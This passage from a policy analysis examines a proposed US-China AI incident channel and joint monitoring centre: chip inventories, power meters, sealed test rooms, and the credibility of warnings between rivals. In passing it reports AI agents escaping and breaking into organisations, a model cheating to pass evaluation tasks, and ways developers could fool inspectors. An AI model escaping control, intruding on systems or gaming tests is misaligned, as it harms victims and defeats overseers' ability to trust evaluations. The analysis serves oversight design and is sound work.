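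Hostile acts are a harder problem for the proposal. Elmgren and Koh would leave clearly adversarial incidents to other channels and keep arguments about attribution out of this one. That makes sense once everyone knows what happened, because a technical office should not have to negotiate over espionage. But on the first day the victim may not know whether an intrusion was deliberate, so the channel would have to accept unexplained intrusions and send them elsewhere only if evidence of a deliberate attack emerged.

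Technicians would also need to pass some incidents up to leaders. Melanie Sisson of Brookings suggested this for any that touch nuclear command systems. An agreed list of such systems would help the duty office decide which incidents to pass up, although neither military would want to reveal how its command network is arranged. Listing broad types of target might be enough.

Chinese specialists have made similar proposals. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and she favours technical exchanges on evaluation, discussions about terminology, incident communication and joint or parallel exercises. Parallel exercises seem an especially promising way to start cautiously. Officials in each capital could separately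 study the same imaginary breach, decide whether they would send a warning and then compare their answers. They would discover disagreements about what should trigger a warning without revealing anything about a real model.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao would start from the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. He wants to turn it into detailed rules with agreed red lines and extend it to countries such as Russia, Britain and France. He thinks it unrealistic to ban AI from nuclear command and communications altogether. This approach builds on something both governments have already accepted, but it would do little to help a hospital attacked by a company's agent. Sun would deal with escaped agents in separate talks on civilian risks.

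Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more concerned about who writes the rules. She supports incident reporting and early warning on high-risk subjects if both sides exchange information on equal terms. She also objects to a closed club of technological powers and wants developing countries included in AI governance. Elmgren and Koh prefer to begin with two countries, because a larger group would be harder to coordinate and bring more competing political aims. They would let others join later, which may be the best compromise. The Medicare breach shows why other countries have an interest, since a channel between Washington and Beijing would have excluded Australia.

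### American reservations

Bessent told CNBC in May that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China. He later warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. After Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this will scrutinize any arrangement that might help its rival catch up.

In a memo before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). American officials and AI companies also accuse Chinese firms of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Beijing calls the accusations groundless.

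These fears are easier to address for some kinds of warning than others. Chinese developers would learn almost nothing about how to build an escaped agent from a list of the accounts and server addresses it used. A description of the flaw it exploited could be more dangerous, because someone might use the same flaw before the system's owner repaired it. Detailed test results would reveal more still, and a competitor who received notice of a capability jump would learn that an approach was working.

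Bessent says the AI race and the safety talks are "two very different" matters. This distinction is reasonable for accidents, since neither country gains much when a hospital's computers fail, but it is less convincing for capability jumps, which are part of the race.

Another worry in Washington is that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to fear roughly the same incidents, so that neither believes it is doing the other a favour. Bessent has instead attributed China's interest to the American lead in AI. If he is right, Beijing could lose interest as its own models improve. But Chinese specialists have also expressed concern about escaped AI agents and criminals, which would remain dangerous even if China were ahead.

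### Chinese reservations

Chinese officials heard much of the American discussion of AI safety while the United States was tightening chip controls. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in New York. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that in November the Commerce Department introduced new restrictions on advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power without buying the hardware. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures during the week of the Shenzhen summit. Days after the summit, Caixin reported in a headline that Washington had put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on an export blacklist.

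The Chinese foreign ministry has dismissed calls by American technology leaders to slow AI development as "fear-mongering". At the UN Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against stretching the idea of national security too far and putting up technological barriers, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported. Cai says more specifically that China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessments or compliance systems that the United States had defined on its own.

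The suspicion has some basis. If Chinese officials helped write a list of dangerous AI capabilities, Washington could later cite it to justify further chip restrictions. Bessent also told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into several organisations that year, so he must have meant deliberate attacks. A Chinese official who heard the remark might still wonder how fairly Washington would describe an incident involving a Chinese company.

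An incident channel is a poor tool for containing China because it would not restrict what Chinese developers could build or buy. At first, Washington might also report more embarrassing incidents than Beijing, since American companies were responsible for most of the publicly known breaches of 2026.

The channel can work without the chip controls being lifted. Moscow and Washington kept exchanging missile launch notices during the war in Ukraine. But those notices have their own agreements and offices, while the AI dialogue is still part of the trade talks. The US-China trade truce faces another deadline on 10 January, and if the talks break down, the officials who are supposed to set up the incident channel may also stop meeting.

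## Designs for a joint AI monitoring centre

The incident channel agreed in September has no way to verify what either government reports, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. If Beijing reported that a new Chinese model was no better than the last one, Washington would have only Beijing's word for it. A joint technical centre would let each government check some of what the other said. It could keep a list of where the most powerful chips are, take readings inside data centres and run one country's tests on the other's models in a sealed room. Researchers have described all of these tools, but most have not been built.

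The designs come mainly from proposals to limit AI development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, including a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Seven of the eight include inspectors in data centres, and seven include a register of where AI chips are. The Oxford report also includes cameras, surprise inspections and monitoring devices on or beside the chips.

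A warning centre could be less thorough than inspectors who verify a limit. The inspectors must be confident that nobody anywhere is breaking the limit, while the centre could miss one hidden project and still give useful notice of others. But the centre would have to work faster, because a warning that arrives a month late may be worthless.

| Instrument | What it reveals | What it leaves hidden | Access it needs | State of development |
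|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and inspection | How many chips a company has, and where | What the chips are computing, and any undeclared site | Company records and entry to data centres | Inspection is familiar from arms control, but only described for AI |
| Power meters | Roughly how hard the chips worked | The purpose of the work | Sensors inside the data centre | Methods for interpreting the readings are unfinished |
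| Network taps | Whether the chips ran only the declared job | The model and data, if the analysis stays secure | Devices on the links between chips | Described; both the taps and the analysis need development |
| Re-running samples | Whether a declared calculation gives the declared result | Jobs that the company never declared | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Described; forgery is an unsolved problem |
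| Sealed test room | Whether a model passes an agreed test | The model and the test questions | The model, and a computer that both sides trust | Described; the shared computers still have to be built |

### Counting the chips

For an inventory, each company would declare its AI chips and their locations, and inspectors would visit to count them. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them, so officials could record them as they left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, that only three firms make the memory those processors need, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

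The chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. It attributed a further 1.12 million chips to China without tracing them to particular companies. It worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

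A government could also leave a site out of its declaration. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. The smallest illegal cluster would be about 600 times smaller than the smallest site satellites can reliably find. MIRI would combine satellite pictures with trade records, whistleblowers and spies, but a small site could still go undetected.

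A warning centre could ignore very small sites for now, since developers need thousands of chips to train a frontier model. It might not be able to ignore them for long. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year:

C(t) = C₀ / 3^t

C₀ is the compute needed today and t is the number of years from now. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 chips to train a certain model today. After about 2.1 years, another developer could train an equally good model in the same time on 10,000 chips, at a site near the limit of what satellites can find. The compute needed can also fall suddenly. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2 by itself.

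MIRI proposes banning much of the research that leads to such savings. That would be far more intrusive than a warning system, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any interest in it. Without a ban, chip counts will gradually become a less reliable guide to what a country's models can do, so the centre would have to test the models as well.

### Meters, taps and repeated calculations

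*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways of checking what declared chips are doing without simply giving a rival the results. Most of its authors work at RAND, an American policy research organisation. The simplest device is a power meter. Inspectors would use its readings to estimate how much computing the chips had done, then subtract the amount used by the jobs the company had declared. A large remainder would suggest an undeclared job.

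The estimate depends on how efficiently the chips worked, which outsiders cannot easily know. A 100-megawatt site could do about 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed. If the company falsely claimed that they ran at only 35%, it could hide one-eighth of the work, or 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That is 25 times the largest training run that MIRI's treaty would allow. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of efficiency among the problems researchers still have to solve.

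Inspectors could also check a declared job by repeating parts of it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The company would first give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of every saved copy, so that it could not alter one later without detection. The inspectors would then choose some intervals at random. For each, they would start from the saved copy, repeat the calculation with the declared code and data, and see whether they arrived at the next copy. If the company had falsified a fraction f of the intervals and the inspectors repeated n of them, their chance of catching at least one false interval would be

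P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the intervals were false, repeating 300 chosen at random would give the inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval. Sampling could save a great deal of computing, but the inspectors would probably miss a single false interval among many thousands.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a false interval when they repeat it. They may not, because AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation. Inspectors would have to accept near matches, and a company might hide something within that margin. It might also write code or choose data that passes the check while serving another purpose. Only three of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include re-running.

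This method would also expose the code and training data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore want the inspectors to use a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both countries have physically secured. The cluster would do the calculation and release only the verdict.

Network taps would copy the intermediate results that thousands of chips constantly exchange during a large training run. In principle, this traffic contains enough evidence to show that the chips ran only the declared job. But a thief could also use it to reconstruct parts of the model, so the analysis would again have to take place in a trusted cluster. The strongest versions of these taps would require companies to redesign the hardware next to their chips.

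Security features built into the chips could give an even closer view, but both governments would have to trust the manufacturer. American companies design many of the most advanced chips, so Chinese officials would have particular reason to fear a hidden back door. Engineers might scan a chip and compare its layout with the published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem too.

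All of this suits a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months, and Baker and colleagues deliberately limited their paper to work on that scale. An escaped agent may need only a few computers for a few hours. To catch one, the centre would need the agent's activity logs and records from the point where a laboratory's network meets the internet. The technology for collecting these is much more ordinary, and OpenAI already has an alarm for unexpected internet use.

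### The sealed test room

A test can measure a dangerous ability directly, however little compute went into the model. But a Chinese tester who wants to examine an American model needs either the model or the developer's help. The developer does not want to hand over the model, and the tester may not want to reveal the questions. A sealed test room would try to protect both, roughly as follows:

1. Engineers from both countries inspect the room's computers and seal them. The computers have no connection to the outside.
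2. The developer loads its model and the testers load their test, both in encrypted form. Neither side can read the other's files.
3. The computers run the test and compare the score with a pass mark that the two governments have already agreed.
4. Only the agreed result leaves the room, for example the single word "passed".
5. Engineers erase the computers' memory while both sides watch.

The room could use the trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly lists mutually trusted data centres among the projects that governments should start early.

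A joint centre would have good reason to keep its test questions from the developer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks could also help to train a model for them. The questions might also reveal which weaknesses the testers' government knew about. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also lists leaked information among the risks of working with a rival.

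A result of "passed" or "failed" reveals at most one bit of information, but repeated tests can reveal more. If a test has whole-number scores from 0 to 100, seven yes-or-no answers with different pass marks are enough to find the exact score, because seven answers can distinguish 2^7, or 128, possibilities. The agreement would therefore have to limit how often each side could test the same model. An exact score would show a rival how far ahead the developer was, though not how to build the model.

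If only a short answer leaves the test room, nobody outside could tell whether the model had cheated to pass, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on some of METR's tasks. One solution would be to let a small mixed team read the record of the model's actions inside the room and leave without notes. Team members might still remember something valuable, but the result would be much more reliable.

The developer could also bring a weaker model than its best one. To detect this, the centre could keep a fingerprint of the model it tested, and inspectors could later look for the same fingerprint in the company's data centre. The chip records would also help, because the other government could ask why a company had declared an enormous training run but never brought in a model from it for testing.

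### What could open first, and at what cost

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that most verification methods need years of research before they can be used, but that many agreements could be verified quite soon if the governments were determined and allowed some access. Baker and colleagues expect interviews with staff and whistleblower programmes to be ready first, since these need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal those people are. A joint centre would face a further difficulty, because China might treat an engineer as a spy for reporting a secret model to an office with American staff.

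Equipping the test room with 1,000 H100 chips would cost about $31 million, based on MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. Either government could afford that, although newer models might need newer chips. Meters and inspectors at every large data centre would cost much more, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the cost of enforcement to rise as smaller sites become important. Companies would also lose money whenever their chips repeated an old calculation instead of doing new work.

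There is a case for funding the research now, before anyone has agreed to a centre. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want faster work on verification tools for parties that distrust each other, although they are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), as summarised by Society Speaks, proposes five lines of effort based on a similar premise, that the United States benefits from keeping its options open for later work with China. This preparation seems sensible because a serious accident could suddenly create a political opening, while the tools would still take years to develop.

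### One alert, from the test room to both capitals

Suppose both countries test their new frontier models at the centre before release, and a Chinese company brings a model to the sealed room. In one test, the model tries to break into a simulated company network. Both governments had predicted that no model would succeed that year, and had agreed that a success would trigger an alert. The model breaks in. The times below are illustrative, but the experience of 2026 gives some idea of what is realistic.

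| Step | What happens | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The Chinese and American duty officers see the word "passed" simultaneously | Nobody, since the governments have already set the pass mark | Minutes |
| Technical check | A mixed team inspects the set-up and repeats the test | The two technical directors, who may disagree in writing | 3 days |
| Joint query | The centre asks who is using the model, who holds copies and what safeguards it has | The Chinese regulator, which puts the questions to the company | 1 day for a first reply |
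| Notice to leaders | Both capitals receive the same text, with any disagreement marked | Each country's head of office, without needing the other's consent | 1 hour |
| Closing report | The centre corrects errors and judges whether the alert was justified | Both heads of office, each of whom may add a dissent | 30 days |

In three days, the technical team could confirm one result, but a broader assessment of the model would take much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest network took 15.4 hours, so repeating the test would take most of a day even if the team ran several attempts at once. The team would also have to check for set-up mistakes, such as the router error in AISI's network.

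The process would be most likely to stall at the joint query. The American officers could not question a Chinese company directly, and Chinese officials might regard a question about who held copies of the model as spying. A fixed list of questions would help, because nobody could then suspect the Americans of making up a question for that particular case. The regulator could answer "not yet known", but it would have to say when it expected to know.

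In practice, the American officer would telephone Washington within minutes of seeing the word "passed", and the Chinese officer would telephone Beijing. Nobody could enforce a rule against this, and Washington would never let a Chinese official delay news about a Chinese model. The formal notice four days later would mainly correct and explain what the leaders had already heard. The first result should therefore include a standard warning that nobody has checked it and that it does not show whether the model is in use.

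Some events cannot wait for a technical check. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning from American and Chinese experts in a long-running security dialogue. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, they say, leaders might have only minutes to judge whether a rival had ordered it. One of the experts, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. In such a case, the centre's duty officers should alert leaders before technicians complete their checks, because its instruments would probably contribute very little in the first few minutes.

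An alert from a data centre would be slower and vaguer than one from the test room. If a power meter showed more work than the company had declared, the mixed team would first repeat some of the declared calculations. It might find only that the chips had run more efficiently than expected. Even proof of a secret training run would not show how capable the resulting model was. The centre would have to ask the company to bring the model to the test room, and the company could refuse unless its government had made such tests compulsory.

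Thirty days is also an ambitious deadline for the closing report. The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face published their findings 36 days after OpenAI's announcement, and they did not have to negotiate the wording with a rival government. Even a late report would be worth the effort, because the two sides could use it to adjust the pass mark before the next test.

### Three possible homes

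Separate national offices would be the quickest design to set up. Each country would staff its own, as the United States and Russia do for missile notices. Paul Triolo suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts in both governments to exchange information and research rather than bargain over concessions.

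The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, produced a related proposal in Venice in 2024. The scientists wanted national AI safety authorities to agree on emergency preparations, including model registration, incident reports and "tripwires" that would set off a planned response. This fits twin offices well, since each authority would remain responsible for its own companies. But the two staffs would not share a screen, and the test room would still need a site.

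With everything at a single bilateral site, the mixed team could start its technical check as soon as a result appeared. But the host country would have an advantage because it would control the building, the electricity and the cables. A site in China would need advanced chips that American law restricts. A site in the United States would require Chinese companies to bring their models within reach of American intelligence. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the National Security Agency was among three agencies that accused six Chinese AI firms of "malicious campaigns" in September. Tax and liability issues could also delay a permanent site, as they did in Moscow.

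A neutral host country would avoid some of these problems. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* calls for the two governments to meet every quarter in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, with working groups active between meetings. Bill, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, drafted it with help from OpenAI's Astra. The proposal is about talks, but the same country could host a test room. The room would need only enough chips to run a model and could fit into an ordinary building. Both sides would still have to guard against the host's intelligence service, and American export rules might apply to the chips there too.

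The most practical combination is probably twin offices for daily messages and a small test room in a neutral country. The offices could open before the test room and keep running if it failed. Meters and inspectors would have to go wherever the data centres are, so they are the hardest part to agree on.

Camp and Bachman (2025) recommend more modest first steps in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*: a summit, official talks on military AI, and more technical experts in unofficial dialogues. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, part of the US nuclear weapons programme, and suggest that its Cooperative Monitoring Center help arrange these. At the first meetings, American and Chinese engineers could run the same test on a public model. Sandia's link to nuclear weapons might put some Chinese participants off, so a university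 or a neutral host might be better for these meetings.

### Companies, institutes and smaller states

The Straits Times lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the reasons to doubt that the planned alert system will work. The developer's engineers would be hard to replace during testing because they know which set-up gets the best results from their model, and the set-up made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. But a company might prefer its model to fail a test if passing would cause trouble. Independent evaluators such as METR could work beside the company's staff, and they would depend less on the developer's goodwill if the two governments paid them and guaranteed their access.

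Each government would also need to know what its own companies were doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a mathematical game to study when two rivals could both hold back from building a general AI. Each first decides how closely to oversee its own industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. RAND concludes that a state cannot prove its compliance to a rival if it cannot see what its own industry is doing, and that whether both can hold back depends on the side for which openness is harder. It suggests that states consider making openness easier for a rival through technical help or a shared monitoring platform. The same reasoning applies to a warning centre, although American politicians would find it hard to pay for better oversight of Chinese companies.

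National AI institutes could supply many of the technical staff. Britain's AISI has more public experience with difficult hacking tests than most, but China would be unlikely to accept it as a neutral judge because Britain is an American ally. Its American counterpart, CAISI, no longer has "safety" in its name. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* interprets such changes as a turn from shared vulnerability towards competitive advantage. Chinese engineers might wonder whether their American colleagues were there to prevent accidents or to study a competitor. A team of testers from several countries might feel less confrontational.

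MIRI would put the United States and China in charge of its agreement through an executive council that could admit other states later. A chip inventory, however, would need some smaller states from the beginning. The Netherlands could report which factories had bought ASML's machines, and South Korea is home to two of the three companies that make the memory used in AI chips. The most valuable production records belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as part of China and would not accept as a member state. The centre might therefore have to get those records from the company under a private contract.

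## What would make a warning believable

Officials who receive a warning from a rival have to consider what the rival might gain by lying. A government could hide a capability jump, exaggerate one to slow the other side down, or blame a runaway model for an attack the government itself had ordered. An honest government would often send the same message as a dishonest one, so the receiver would learn very little from the message alone. The receiver can learn more from its own evidence and from what the sender does to back up the message.

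### Reasons to lie

Hiding a capability jump is the easiest deception, because a government only has to keep quiet and a rival's tests of released models would miss the jump.

Exaggerating a jump seems less attractive. A government might claim one to convince its rival that the race was lost, but the rival could ask for a demonstration or spend more.

A government might feign alarm about a rival's AI models to justify sanctions or get its inspectors into a laboratory. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that a standard for blaming states for cyberattacks should exclude claims that rest on classified evidence the accused state cannot test. Applied to warnings about AI, such a rule would block some feigned alarms but also some true ones, because a government's best evidence about a foreign laboratory may come from a spy.

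The most tempting lie is probably to pass off an attack as an accident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former American officials and policy analysts advised the president after a fictional cyberattack of unknown origin killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, the participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not do both. The exercises did not include a false confession, but the responses show that an attacker who convinced Washington that its model had escaped could avoid retaliation and be treated as a partner.

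Technical evidence may not expose the lie. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that human attackers leave fewer clues when AI carries out more of the attack. An AI system could also imitate the coding style of a known hacking group. Investigators would still have other evidence, such as motives, payments and the ownership of the servers involved.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three questions that a confession can easily blur: whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. A state could truthfully say that an American company's model acted but falsely claim that nobody ordered it. It could also admit that a military agent strayed but leave out the agent's mission. Just Security warns that the stakes in such a case could be much higher than in the attack on Hugging Face.

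### Why a denial persuades so little

Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital, and Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered it. Washington denies it. Beijing can update its estimate as follows:

odds of an attack after the message = odds before × P(message if attack) / P(message if accident)

An innocent government would certainly deny the charge, and so would a guilty one. The fraction is 1, and Beijing should still think 30%.

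Now suppose Washington hands over the agent's complete activity logs. Say, with invented numbers, that an innocent government would do this nine times in ten and a guilty one only one time in ten, because the logs would show the order. The fraction is then 1/9, and Beijing's estimate should fall to about 5%. The logs are persuasive because handing them over would harm a guilty government much more than an innocent one. An offer of $100 million in compensation would be weaker evidence, since it costs both the same and the guilty one may have more to gain from being believed.

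*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model of rivals who misread each other. Under standard assumptions, costless messages between them carry no information. Messages become partly informative once sending them has even a very small cost, provided that the cost differs between types of sender. A warning may therefore be worth reading even without a large cost to the sender.

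In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal credible, which he calls tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own voters will punish them for breaking. They sink costs by taking a step that is costly at once, such as mobilising troops. In the hospital case, a president could tie his hands by stating publicly that no American agency was involved, or sink costs by ordering the company to shut the model down while investigators worked.

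Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost, those the sender pays in instalments and those it can later reduce. In its experiments, all four kinds could make a message more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs are reported as doing so even when they were low. An AI developer could send a similar signal by suspending a model until a joint team had confirmed the developer's account. An honest developer would expect the suspension to end within days, while a dishonest one would have to fear a long suspension.

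Such gestures will not work between every pair of rivals. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (2020) reports laboratory experiments that strongly support the direction of the effects Kydd predicted. This is encouraging, but people in a laboratory risk far less than governments do.

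A state's record of admitting its own failures is another costly signal, and the receiver can partly check it. Suppose Beijing discovers 20 break-ins by American agents on its own over two years, and Washington had already reported 18 of them. Beijing would have some reason to believe Washington's next report, but less if Washington could guess which break-ins Beijing would find and had reported only those.

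Good records are also less reassuring when the stakes are very high. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could behave well for years, then break its promises once it had a decisive lead. Its reputation would restrain it little by then, because it would no longer expect to need other states. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and note that a country's intentions can change with its leaders. A long record of honest reports should therefore count for a good deal when a hospital's computers fail, but for much less when a government denies that it has made a breakthrough.

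### How often an alarm would be right

Evidence that the receiver gathers itself has a different weakness, which is that most alarms about rare events are false. Take some invented numbers. A real capability jump happens in 1 week out of 500. A detector catches 90% of real jumps but also raises a false alarm in 2% of ordinary weeks. The chance that an alarm is right is

P = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

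How often an alarm is right depends on the chance of a jump in any week, the share of jumps that the detector catches, and the rate of false alarms. Even with a detector that sounds excellent, the government should expect 0.9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones in 500 weeks, so an alarm would be right about 8% of the time.

A second detector makes a warning much more believable if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both would then raise a false alarm in only 0.04% of ordinary weeks (0.02 × 0.02), and both would catch 81% of real jumps. When both raised an alarm, they would be right about 80% of the time. However, requiring both to agree would miss 19% of real jumps, compared with 10% for one detector.

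The two governments could get round this by treating an alarm from one detector differently from an alarm from both. If either detector raised an alarm, one government could question the other. That would catch 99% of jumps and cause about two needless telephone calls a year, which seems tolerable. Leaders would hear of a probable jump only if both detectors raised an alarm, and a false warning would reach them about once in 48 years.

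All this depends on the detectors being independent, and they may well not be. If Washington and Beijing ran the same test, they would share its faults, such as the router error in AISI's simulated network. If both relied on the developer's report, they would have only one source. This second problem is a realistic worry, because governments in a simulated crisis depended on what the developer chose to share (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

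Even a small overlap in what causes the detectors' false alarms makes a warning much less believable. The table uses the same invented numbers as above and changes only the share of each detector's false alarms that comes from a common cause.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance that an alarm from both detectors is right |
|---:|---:|
| None | 80% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 14% |
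| All | 8% |

A mediocre detector of a different kind can therefore be more useful than a second excellent one of the same kind. When two detectors that each catch only 70% of jumps, but have unrelated faults, both report a jump, they are right 71% of the time. That figure falls to 16% for two detectors that each catch 99% of jumps but share half their false alarms. A power meter and a hacking test would therefore make a better pair than two hacking tests. However, neither government knows the real error rates of such instruments, so neither could yet do this calculation for an actual alarm.

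The answer also depends heavily on what officials believed beforehand. If they expected a jump in 1 week out of 20, they should give the same single alarm a 70% chance of being right. That reasoning is correct if they have evidence for the 1-in-20 estimate. If they based it only on a bad relationship with the other country, the alarm will seem to confirm their fears without adding much.

People already start with different assumptions about different countries. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research non-profit EleutherAI, on the attack on Hugging Face: "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare."

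### What proof gives away

A sender could often prove that its warning was true by letting the other side inspect, but the inspection would reveal more than the proof required. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

In their mathematical model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to monitor it. Monitoring has to satisfy two conditions at once:

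τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

τ is the chance that the monitors detect cheating. Below τ_min, cheating pays. Above τ_max, the monitors learn so much of military value that their government would rather exploit it than keep the agreement. If τ_min is higher than τ_max, no amount of access will do. Coe and Vaynman also show that if looking revealed nothing else of military use, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

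Iraq is an instructive case. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing UN inspectors. The inspectors most needed to see sites that included Saddam Hussein's palaces, and to interview staff of the office that had hidden the weapons programmes, which also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

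A government that refuses to open a data centre may be protecting something other than the secret its rival suspects, and may even be hiding weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Inspections can be designed to limit what the inspectors see. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Both sides accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

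Three things that an AI developer might disclose come out very differently on this test.

| Disclosure | What the rival could confirm | What the rival could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| A test score | How well the model did on one test | Knowledge of how far ahead the developer is |
| The model's weights | Almost anything about how the model behaves | The model itself |
| A data centre's location | That the site exists, and roughly how big it is | A target for spies, saboteurs or missiles |

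A test score involves the smallest trade-off, provided it comes from a sealed test room, because a score that the developer announced would be just another unverified claim.

Giving the rival the model's weights would be the most convincing proof of a capability jump, because the rival could test the model for months. It would also be the most foolish proof to offer, because the rival could copy and use the model, and the developer could never take it back. If the weights are already public, the developer gives up nothing more by sharing them.

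Satellites can already find the biggest data centres, so declaring their locations gives little away and proves little. A hidden site would interest a rival much more, and its owner would have much more to lose by declaring it. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar by Vaynman, makes the general point that information helpful for monitoring an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

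Inspecting AI sites seems likely to expose more unrelated secrets than inspecting missiles. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing other secrets to be mild where a site contains few secrets besides the one under inspection. A data centre that trains a frontier model may hold the developer's methods, its customers' data and perhaps military work on the same machines. But private companies own the main American sites, so inspectors there would presumably see less of military value than on an army base.

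*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes mechanisms on AI chips that would act as a trusted third party, confirming that a company was following agreed rules without revealing its work. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off, but only if both states trust it and neither fears that the other has compromised it. Those conditions would be hard for a chip to meet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a determined state might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification.

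Domestic politics may also change how much access states will allow. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make adversaries more willing to reach agreements. Adversaries that had relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring. Those that had expected deception may take a calculated risk on intensive verification. If she is right, Beijing or Washington might accept an inspection after a change of leadership that it would reject today.

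### Which remedies would help

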